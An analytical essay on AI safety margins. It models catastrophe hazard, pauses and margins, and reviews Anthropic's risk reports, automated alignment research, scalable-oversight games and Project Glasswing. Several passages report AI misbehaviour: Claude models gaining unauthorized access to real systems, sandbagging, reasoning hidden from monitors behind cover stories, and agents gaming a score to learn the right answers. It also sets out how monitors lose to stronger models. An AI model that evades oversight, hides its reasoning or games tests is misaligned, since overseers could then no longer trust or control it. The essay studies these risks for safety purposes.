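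The incidents show how long it can take to gain such knowledge. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests built by an outside partner, after a setup error connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three of the cases. It didn't find the fourth, which had happened in January, until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

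A gap in safeguards can last even longer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company had overlooked the gap, so an earlier risk rating had been too low.

Outside reviewers have found other weaknesses. Anthropic's previous report, in February, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low", relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. In its review of the same section of the August report (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

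Since July, that threshold has been progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so in its stock-market filing. The estimated speedup is about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

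Outside reviews also vary in how much they can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers working on those terms can find flaws in an argument, but they can't discover that a filter has been off for eleven months unless the company has already found out.

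### Scoring safety like capability

A much simpler method would be to give each model a safety score and compare it with its capability score. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's "AI-45° Law" does this on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Under the law, the two should rise together along the diagonal. Safety can lag behind capability for a while, but a lasting gap raises the risk of catastrophe, and safety that runs ahead of capability may hold back innovation unnecessarily. A "yellow line" gives early warning that capability is outrunning safety, and a "red line" marks irreversible catastrophic dangers that developers must never reach.

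*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the laboratory, plots leading models this way, using capability and safety scores from a public website of evaluation data. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 scored significantly higher on capability than on safety. The paper concludes that safety has lagged far behind capability.

The conclusion may be true, but the plot is weak evidence for it because the two scores have no common unit. Suppose a model scores 80 on a capability test and 60 on a safety test, which puts it well below the diagonal. If the testers replace the hardest safety questions with easier ones and the same model now scores 85, it sits above the diagonal. The top of a safety range, by contrast, is itself a level of capability, so subtracting it from the frontier makes sense.

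A safety score also describes how a model responds to test questions, while the safety range depends on the setup around the model too. Two companies could run the same model, with the same score, and only one of them might have a working monitor. An average can also hide a rare but serious failure, because a model that behaves well in 99% of cases and escapes in the other 1% would get an excellent score.

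Scores like these are still useful for tracking trends if the tests stay fixed and the models can't recognize them. A falling safety score on a fixed test is a good reason to review the safety case.

### When tests mislead

The worry that models recognize tests applies to nearly all the evidence so far. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, and clean results are then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, argued that developers would eventually need a second kind of safety case, showing that their tests reliably find what they are meant to find.

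In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were attacking real organizations. A model that trusts such instructions may do real harm while believing it is in an exercise. Making tests look like real use is therefore not enough, because a model can also mistake real use for a test.

Underperformance on tests can make the frontier look lower than it is. The cause is often innocent, such as poor tools or too little compute, and METR tries to remove such causes before it scores a model. But a model could also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose an agent at 65 performs like one at 55. Its developer then measures a gap of −5 when the true gap is +5, and relaxes when it should be worried. Cheating on tests can make a model look more capable than it is, so a developer can't correct for both cheating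 and sandbagging by adjusting scores in one direction.

For several years developers have had a partial remedy, because models wrote out their reasoning before acting and a monitor could check it for signs of cheating or deceit. This becomes less effective as models learn to do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT is "chain of thought", the written reasoning) puts Astra's 50% horizon without visible reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Astra might therefore be able to plan an act of sabotage that would take a person 20 minutes to plan, without writing down anything a monitor could detect.

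Mills' sources also describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitor. Losing readable reasoning affects the safety range itself as well as the estimate of it. If a developer's safeguards depend on readable reasoning, its safety range ends roughly where models no longer need to write their reasoning down.

### Choosing a margin of safety

Since both estimates can be wrong, a developer should stop some distance short of where it thinks its range ends. Suppose it puts its frontier at 55 with a standard deviation of 2, and the top of its range at 60 with a standard deviation of 6. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the gap is

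√(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3

The estimated gap is −5, but the true gap has a 21% chance of being positive. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have needed a margin of 1.645 × 6.3, or about 10.4 points, which means stopping just short of 50. The acceptable chance depends on how likely a positive gap is to end in catastrophe.

Better tests of the frontier would hardly help this developer, which would need a margin of 9.9 points even if it knew its frontier exactly. Halving the uncertainty about the safety range instead, from 6 to 3, would cut the margin to 5.9. A company that spends most of its evaluation budget on capability tests is probably trying to improve the wrong estimate.

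The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that hides its abilities makes the frontier look lower and the safeguards look better than they are. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, the margin grows from 10.4 to about 11.9. The developer also needs to allow for the frontier rising between tests. If it rises ten points a year and the developer tests every three months, the margin grows by another 2.5 points, so the developer should stop at about 46.

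The 6 is the hardest figure to justify. A developer can estimate it roughly from its own record, by checking how often it later found that a safeguard had been off or that an incident had gone unnoticed. But a record from weaker models is poor evidence about a sudden change at larger scale, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, and a bell curve may understate how often large surprises occur. Taking small steps in capability and testing after each one limits how far a single surprise can move the frontier.

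Bowman argues that tests need a buffer so that they give warning before the danger arrives. He adds that false alarms also do harm, since an unwarranted pause is expensive and makes the policy less credible. The buffer also has to cover the time people spend arguing about whether the alarm has gone off. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, almost four months later. At ten points a year, the frontier rises about three points in that time, so the warning line should be at least three points below the level at which the developer has to stop.

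## Turning the gap into a probability of catastrophe

The margin a developer needs depends partly on how bad it is to be wrong. Carlsmith's diagram shows only whether an agent is inside the red line or past it, but an agent one point past the line is presumably less dangerous than one 20 points past, and a day past it is less dangerous than a year. To get a probability of catastrophe, the user of the model has to decide how dangerous a gap of each size is and then work out how long the gap lasts.

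### Hazard

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, replace the sharp line with a hazard, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The two economists mainly study whether rival firms would hold back of their own accord, but their treatment of risk works just as well for a single developer. If D is the gap, the hazard is

λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0

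λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0

Here λ₀, which may be zero, is a sudden jump in hazard at the line. The other part, φ(D), starts at zero and never falls as the gap widens.

Hazards add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard H. To turn H into a probability, cut the period into many short intervals of length dt. The chance of getting through one interval without a catastrophe is 1 − λdt. Multiplying all these chances together gives e^(−H) as the intervals shrink, so

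P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. H roughly equals the probability when H is small, but increasingly exceeds it as H grows. The AI Futures Project's 75% chance of takeover at full speed corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and doubling that H gives a probability of 94%.

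### Racing for a year and then pausing

Suppose the frontier and the top of the safety range start at the same level. The frontier rises one unit a month, and the top of the range rises g units a month, where g is between 0 and 1. The hazard is 0.002 a month for every unit of gap, with no extra jump when the frontier first passes the top of the range. The developer races for T = 12 months, realizes it has gone too far, and stops raising the frontier until the range catches up. These numbers are made up to illustrate how the growth rates, the hazard and the length of the race combine.

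While the developer races, the gap grows by 1 − g units a month and reaches (1 − g)T. On a graph of the gap against time, this is a triangle with an area of (1 − g)T²/2. During the pause the frontier stands still and the range closes the gap at g units a month, which takes (1 − g)T/g months. That adds a triangle with an area of (1 − g)²T²/(2g). Adding the areas and multiplying by 0.002 gives

H = 0.002 × T²(1 − g)/(2g)

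| Speed of safety progress, g | Largest gap | Length of pause | H | Share of H from the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 48 months | 0.576 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 12 months | 0.144 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3 months | 0.036 | 20% | 3.5% |

A pause after overshooting is therefore not safe. At g = 0.5, the developer runs as much risk during the pause as it did while racing. Pausing is still much better than carrying on, since a second year of racing would bring H to 0.288 (a 25% chance of catastrophe) and leave a gap of 12 units. Slowing the frontier to match the safety range's speed works only for a developer that is still at or below the line. After overshooting, it would hold the gap at six units and add 0.012 to H every month indefinitely.

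The pause also has to apply to capability work alone. If safety work stopped too, the six-unit gap would never close, and the chance of catastrophe during the wait would pass 50% in just under five years.

Speeding up safety work lowers H more than proportionally. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 is a 60% increase, but it cuts H by three quarters, because faster safety progress both narrows the gap that racing opens and shortens the pause needed to close it. A 1% rise in g lowers H by about 1/(1 − g) percent, which is 2% when g is 0.5 and 5% when g is 0.8. H also scales with the square of racing time, T², so a developer with g = 0.5 that stops after six months instead of twelve cuts H by three quarters without improving its safety work.

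The case leaves out factors that could raise or lower the total. If the hazard jumps by 0.005 a month as soon as the developer leaves the safety range, the increase lasts for all T/g months spent outside it. At g = 0.5 that is 24 months, and H rises from 0.144 to 0.264, or a 23% chance of catastrophe. The hazard inside the range is also not zero. A tolerated risk of 0.2% a month adds 0.048 to H over the same 24 months, which by itself would raise the chance of catastrophe from 13% to about 17%.

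On the other hand, a developer can also switch off its newest agents when it pauses training. This would probably lower the hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard depend on the most capable system so far, whether or not anyone is running it. If switching the agents off cut the hazard by three quarters during the pause, H would fall from 0.144 to 0.09 and the probability of catastrophe to a little under 9%, so pausing training alone is a much weaker measure.

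The same arithmetic shows how much a margin of safety reduces the risk. The developer with an estimated gap of −5 and a standard deviation of 6.3 faces no hazard if its best guess is right. But averaging over the whole bell curve, and counting every negative gap as zero, gives an expected overshoot of about 0.8 points. At 0.002 per point, that is a 1.7% chance of catastrophe over a year in which the gap doesn't change. With the larger margin of 10.4 points, roughly double the first, the chance falls by more than four fifths, to about 0.3%.

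### Time spent at a level and steps to the next

In the worked case, all the danger comes from where the frontier stands relative to the range. This is state hazard, which builds up with time spent at a capability level. For example, agents already at work might try to escape on any day. Step hazard instead builds up with each advance to a higher level. A training run, for instance, might produce a system with aims nobody foresaw, and that danger comes with the run whether it happens this year or next. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

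The two kinds of hazard respond differently to speed. Suppose a developer has to climb ten levels. The state hazard is 0.004 a month at every level, and each step up carries a hazard of 0.006. At one level a month, the state hazard adds up to 0.04 and the step hazard to 0.06, so H is 0.10. At half the speed, the step hazard is still 0.06, but the state hazard doubles to 0.08 and H rises to 0.14. Slowing down makes this climb more dangerous because the developer doesn't use the extra time to reduce either hazard.

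If safety work removes about 18% of all remaining hazard every month, the fast climb has an H of 0.043 and the slow one 0.034. The state hazard still rises a little with the slower climb, from 0.017 to 0.020, but the step hazard falls from 0.026 to 0.015 because the developer takes most of its steps with better protection. Without the step hazard, slowing down would still add risk in this example, even with this safety work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, proves this for any climb on which every level is equally dangerous and safety knowledge grows steadily with time. Slowing down reduces state hazard only when the higher levels are sufficiently more dangerous than the lower ones.

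Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the best-developed argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the world's level of technology, so faster progress means less time spent at dangerous levels. This lowers the total risk if technology eventually makes the world safe. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make things worse. Freezing technology at a level with some hazard also makes catastrophe certain in the end. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, which strengthens the case for growth. The revised version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

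This seems to contradict the worked case, in which a slower frontier would have been safer. The two differ on whether safety improves with time or with technology. Fudenberg and Koh's range rises by g a month however fast the frontier moves. If the developer in the worked case had climbed at half speed while g stayed at 0.5, no gap would have opened and H would have been zero. But if safety progress depended entirely on having more capable AI, halving the frontier's speed would also have halved g. The developer would have passed through the same gaps at half the pace, and H would have doubled to 0.288 by the time it had climbed the same 12 units and closed the gap.

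Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth lowers the chance of survival, contrary to their main result. Protective tools and policies improve over time regardless of the level of technology, A, and the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard over all future time adds up to 2 and civilization has a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. Their main result also concerns speeding up all technology evenly, and they note that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding or slowing everything. Holding back AI capability while safety research continues is also selective, so their argument for growth doesn't count against it.

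Step hazard may also depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it vary with the pace of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the pace halves the time needed for the same progress and multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. For AI, a value above 1 seems plausible to the extent that a developer rushing from one training run to the next has less chance to learn from each. A value below 1 is possible if one safety effort can cover many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens covers every laboratory in a city.

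A pause can also make later progress faster, because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits. Gan builds a scenario on the AI Futures Project's 18-month path from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer then gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the probability if it starts after month 12.8, when waiting is more dangerous. A steady slowdown that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises it by 5.4 points. The benefit of the early pause depends on ζ being 1. If ζ is higher, the rush to catch up could cancel that benefit.

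### When another month of delay is worth it

A developer deciding whether to wait has to compare the protection it gains with the danger it sits through. Gan puts the condition for a short delay as

m × A > w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety work removes, A is now the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for the month. Take the developer in the worked case at the end of its year of racing, with a six-unit gap and a w of 0.012. If a month of safety work removes 8% of later hazard, waiting pays only if the hazard ahead is more than 0.15. With 0.5 still ahead, a month of delay saves a net 0.028. With 0.1 ahead, it adds 0.004.

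In Gan's scenario, a month of delay at the start saves about 0.117. The value of delay turns negative at month 15.9 of 18, when the current AI is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This result depends on the danger ending once AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. If the danger is expected to continue, a larger A is appropriate, and even a late delay may be worthwhile.

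Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives another reason to delay late in development rather than early. Once a system capable enough to matter exists, researchers can study it directly instead of guessing from its predecessors, and can use its abilities in their work. He expects rapid safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In the condition above, m is then small until the system exists and briefly large afterward. The plan is attractive only if w is small at that stage, so the developer must be able to contain the system while studying it.

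Delay also has a cost from dangers unrelated to the developer's own AI. The simplest version of the problem treats superintelligence as a single launch. Let q be the chance that launching now ends in catastrophe, r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces q, and δ the yearly hazard from everything else. A year's wait raises the chance of success, 1 − q, by about rq, and costs a fraction δ of it. Waiting therefore pays as long as

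r × q/(1 − q) > δ

Bostrom summarizes this as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the same as waiting as long as q > δ/(r + δ). Suppose q starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so r is about 0.105. If the background hazard δ is 0.1% a year, the developer should wait about 38 years, until q is just under 1%.

The background risk to humanity may be even lower than that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the reduction in AI risk from a one-year delay, about 1%, with the 0.0001% the delay adds in natural existential risk. It also cites an estimate of one in 1,000 per century for existential risk from nuclear war. If figures like these are right, the risk of other catastrophes is a poor reason to hurry AI development.

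Bostrom reaches much shorter delays because he counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which is a hazard of 2.5% a year, and that success would extend this to 1,400 years. The launch date that maximizes their expected years of life is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[q₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where q₀ is the starting risk, m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1400 the rate afterward. With the same 50% starting risk and the same safety progress, the best time to launch comes after about nine years, when the risk is still 19%. The difference between nine years and 38 has nothing to do with evidence about AI. It comes from whose survival counts, and Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. Someone who gives them much weight should accept far less risk and wait much longer.

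Both background rates may be irrelevant for a developer already outside its safety range. In the worked case, a gap of six units carries a 13% chance of catastrophe a year, about five times Bostrom's death rate. Most of the expected harm from waiting then comes from the AI the developer has already built, and withdrawing that AI from use may reduce the harm more than hurrying toward a launch would.

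### No one has measured these hazards

Every hazard rate in these calculations is an assumption. A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there are no data for estimating how often it happens at a given gap. As with clean test runs, three years without a catastrophe would rule out only a constant hazard above about 8% a month, with 95% confidence, and most of those months would have involved weaker systems than today's. The benefit of delay is just as uncertain. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so m is unknown.

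Published estimates of the overall risk don't narrow the probability much. Gan cites 75% from the AI Futures Project, 25% from a forecasting group for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover different events and periods, but a 75% risk implies a cumulative hazard 27 times that of a 5% risk. With g at 0.5, the worked case would need a hazard of about 0.0007 a month per unit of gap, instead of 0.002, to produce a 5% risk, and about 0.019 to produce a 75% risk.

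Comparisons between policies are more robust than the probabilities themselves. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts H by three quarters whether the hazard per unit is 0.0007 or 0.019. This comparison still assumes that the hazard grows in proportion to the gap. If it grew with the square of the gap, the same improvement would cut H by nine tenths. Fudenberg and Koh rule out that shape by assuming that each further unit of gap adds no more hazard than the last, while in Gan's scenario danger rises exponentially with capability. The priority is never to cross the line if most of the hazard arrives in a jump there, but if the hazard starts small and then climbs steeply, a brief, slight overshoot is tolerable and the priority is to stop soon afterward.

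## Using AI labor to raise the safety range

The developer that raced for a year and then paused would have cut its cumulative hazard by three quarters if its safety range had risen by 0.8 units a month instead of 0.5. Hiring more safety researchers could provide part of that increase, but they are scarce, and AI labor is much easier to expand. Carlsmith calls using AI labor to raise the safety range "AI for AI safety". AI systems could research how to shape the motivations of other AI systems, oversee more capable ones, strengthen the outside world against rogue AI, and evaluate risks. He also hopes they will help rivals reach verifiable agreements, though that would hold back the frontier rather than raise the range.

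### A higher level or a faster climb

AI labor can raise the range once, or it can make the range rise faster from then on. In the worked case, the frontier rises one unit a month and the range rises half a unit. If AI agents fix a batch of known weaknesses just before the race begins, raising the range by three units, and then do nothing more, the frontier takes six months to leave the range. This one-time lift is exactly as good as raising the speed of safety progress to 0.8 units a month if the race lasts a year, but much worse if it lasts two.

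| What AI labor does | H, one-year race and pause | Chance of catastrophe | H, two-year race and pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.144 | 13% | 0.576 | 44% |
| Raises the range once, by 3 units | 0.036 | 3.5% | 0.324 | 28% |
| Raises the speed from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.036 | 3.5% | 0.144 | 13% |

Raising the safety range once by b units delays the overshoot by b/(1 − g) months, where g is the number of units the range rises each month. The gap between the frontier and the range then grows as fast as it would have without the one-off rise. Increasing g keeps the gap smaller for as long as the increase lasts, and if g reaches 1, the gap never opens.

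Fixing a flaw in one program raises the safety range once. A service that checks all new code every month comes closer to making the range rise faster, because it also covers code not yet written. A training method that stops one model from lying could do either, depending on whether it works on the next model.

### Why human safety work alone would fall behind

AI labor is already speeding up capability research. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. METR later estimated a smaller increase in the pace of progress, with capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. Amodei also thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about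 the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors.

Carlsmith fears that capability research will get fast, plentiful AI labor while safety research still depends on a small number of slower human researchers. If a developer has a five-point margin, and its capability frontier rises ten points a year while its safety range rises six, the margin lasts fifteen months. If AI doubles the speed of the frontier and human researchers keep raising the range by six points a year, the margin lasts just over four months.

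Speeding up safety work by the same factor isn't enough either. If AI doubles both speeds, the frontier rises 20 points a year and the range rises 12, so the margin is gone in seven and a half months. Safety progress would have to more than triple in speed to keep the margin constant. A developer whose safety progress was already slower than its capability progress therefore needs AI to speed up safety by a larger factor than capability, or it needs to slow the frontier.

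Human labor alone could still be enough if alignment is easy, or if developers hold the frontier back for a long time, but Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on either. He thinks a strategy that gives up on AI labor bears a heavy burden of proof, though he also calls AI labor the most dangerous tool available.

### Research on AI motivations

If researchers find a way to train the agent at 65 that reliably removes any inclination to escape, the monitor and the sealed environment only have to guard against accidents. The top of the safety range then moves from 60 to above 65.

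To find such a method, a researcher proposes a candidate, trains a model with it and tests how the model behaves. The researcher then checks that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations and hasn't damaged the model's other abilities, and starts again with a better idea. AI systems have long helped with parts of this work, such as grading a model's answers during training or reading its reasoning for signs of cheating. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers tried having AI systems do nearly all of it.

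For the first of these experiments, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they chose a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn the task from these unreliable labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

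If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each starting from a different research direction and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents worked much faster when the researchers gave them different starting directions, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

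The comparison is somewhat skewed in the agents' favor, because the humans were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents also cheated in ways nobody had predicted, for instance by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn which answers were right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, described the results, with many caveats, as early signs that AI research can be automated.

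The methods also didn't always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score, but it didn't produce a method that raised Anthropic's own safety range.

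A second experiment, in August, came closer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, power seeking, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior. To test each idea, an agent could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Three to five public tests measured the result, and an idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The researchers hid another test from the agents.

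For all ten behaviors, the agents' top method improved the model on the hidden test. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although the check would have missed a drop smaller than about 11 points.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents took 6.4 hours to pass it. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent team's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from one of the human ideas than when they chose their own direction. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for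 the human researchers.

The most relevant test for the safety range used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's capabilities index, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the stronger model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviors. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

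If the audit is a fair measure, Sonnet did much of the work needed to make a slightly more capable model safe to use. However, people already knew how to measure the behaviors involved, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A developer that can't yet trust an agent's motivations can have a trusted model monitor it. Suppose the developer trusts its agent with a capability of 55 and wants to use one with a capability of 65. The trusted agent reads the code the stronger agent writes, checks the commands it issues and stops anything suspicious. If this works, the safety range extends to 65, ten points above the overseer's capability. How far the range can extend depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap between the two agents grows.

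Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They had many language models play both roles and rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

so a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They could then estimate how often oversight would succeed when the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability.

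| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

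Debate looks best, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games the overseer usually loses. The backdoor result is worrying because that game most resembles a job developers give monitors today. But smarter opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

These success rates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. In "nested" oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If greater general ability helps both sides equally, the total gap is Δ, there are n steps, and the overseer would have an advantage of a points against an equally capable opponent, then

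P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))]^n

Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead and the overseer's advantage, a, is 400. Oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, and 33% with four, which is the highest rate for any number of steps. If a is 800, four or five steps succeed about 88% of the time. If a is 0, a single step is best and succeeds only about 1% of the time. Small steps therefore help only where catching misbehavior is easier than getting away with it, and a developer may gain more from making the overseer's job easier than from adding steps. For example, the developer could require agents to write short, simple programs where it is hard to hide anything.

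The percentages are poor estimates for real systems. The models in the games misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the backdoors were simpler than real ones. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but an overseer that misses something at one step may let through a corrupted successor that misses more at the next. The downward trend is more informative than any single figure. A developer can't assume that a monitor that works on today's agent will work on a much more capable one.

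### Software security and Project Glasswing

Safety can also improve without any change to the agent or its overseer. An agent that wants to escape, copy itself or take over other people's computers has to get through software, and fixing a flaw in that software removes a possible route. If the software around the agent at 65 is secure enough, the agent may be unable to get out even if it tries, and the safety range rises. Carlsmith thinks AI labor could in principle transform the world's computer security, especially if AI systems can prove mathematically that enough code is secure.

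Anthropic began a large test of this idea in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave about 50 organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the program, called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the program would be extended to about 150 more organizations.

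Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it.

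Most of the open-source flaws remain unfixed. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, according to a copy of its public tally posted to a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. The share with known fixes had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws the models had produced.

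Human labor limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, design a fix and release it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that fix their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the early figures suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period is over. The security company VulnCheck has questioned whether the flaws are as severe as Claude rated them. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Claude rated high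 or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical.

None of these counts measures how much the new model contributed. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separated finding flaws from building exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) on an index combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building.

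The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. On curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Both are useful because they save scarce human time.

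Making one stage much faster with AI speeds up the whole job only a little. Suppose finding a flaw takes a quarter of the work of eliminating it, and AI makes that quarter ten times faster. The whole job then takes 0.75 + 0.025 = 77.5% as long, so the same people can eliminate only 29% more flaws. For a lasting speedup, AI would also have to check reports, write fixes and get them installed. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

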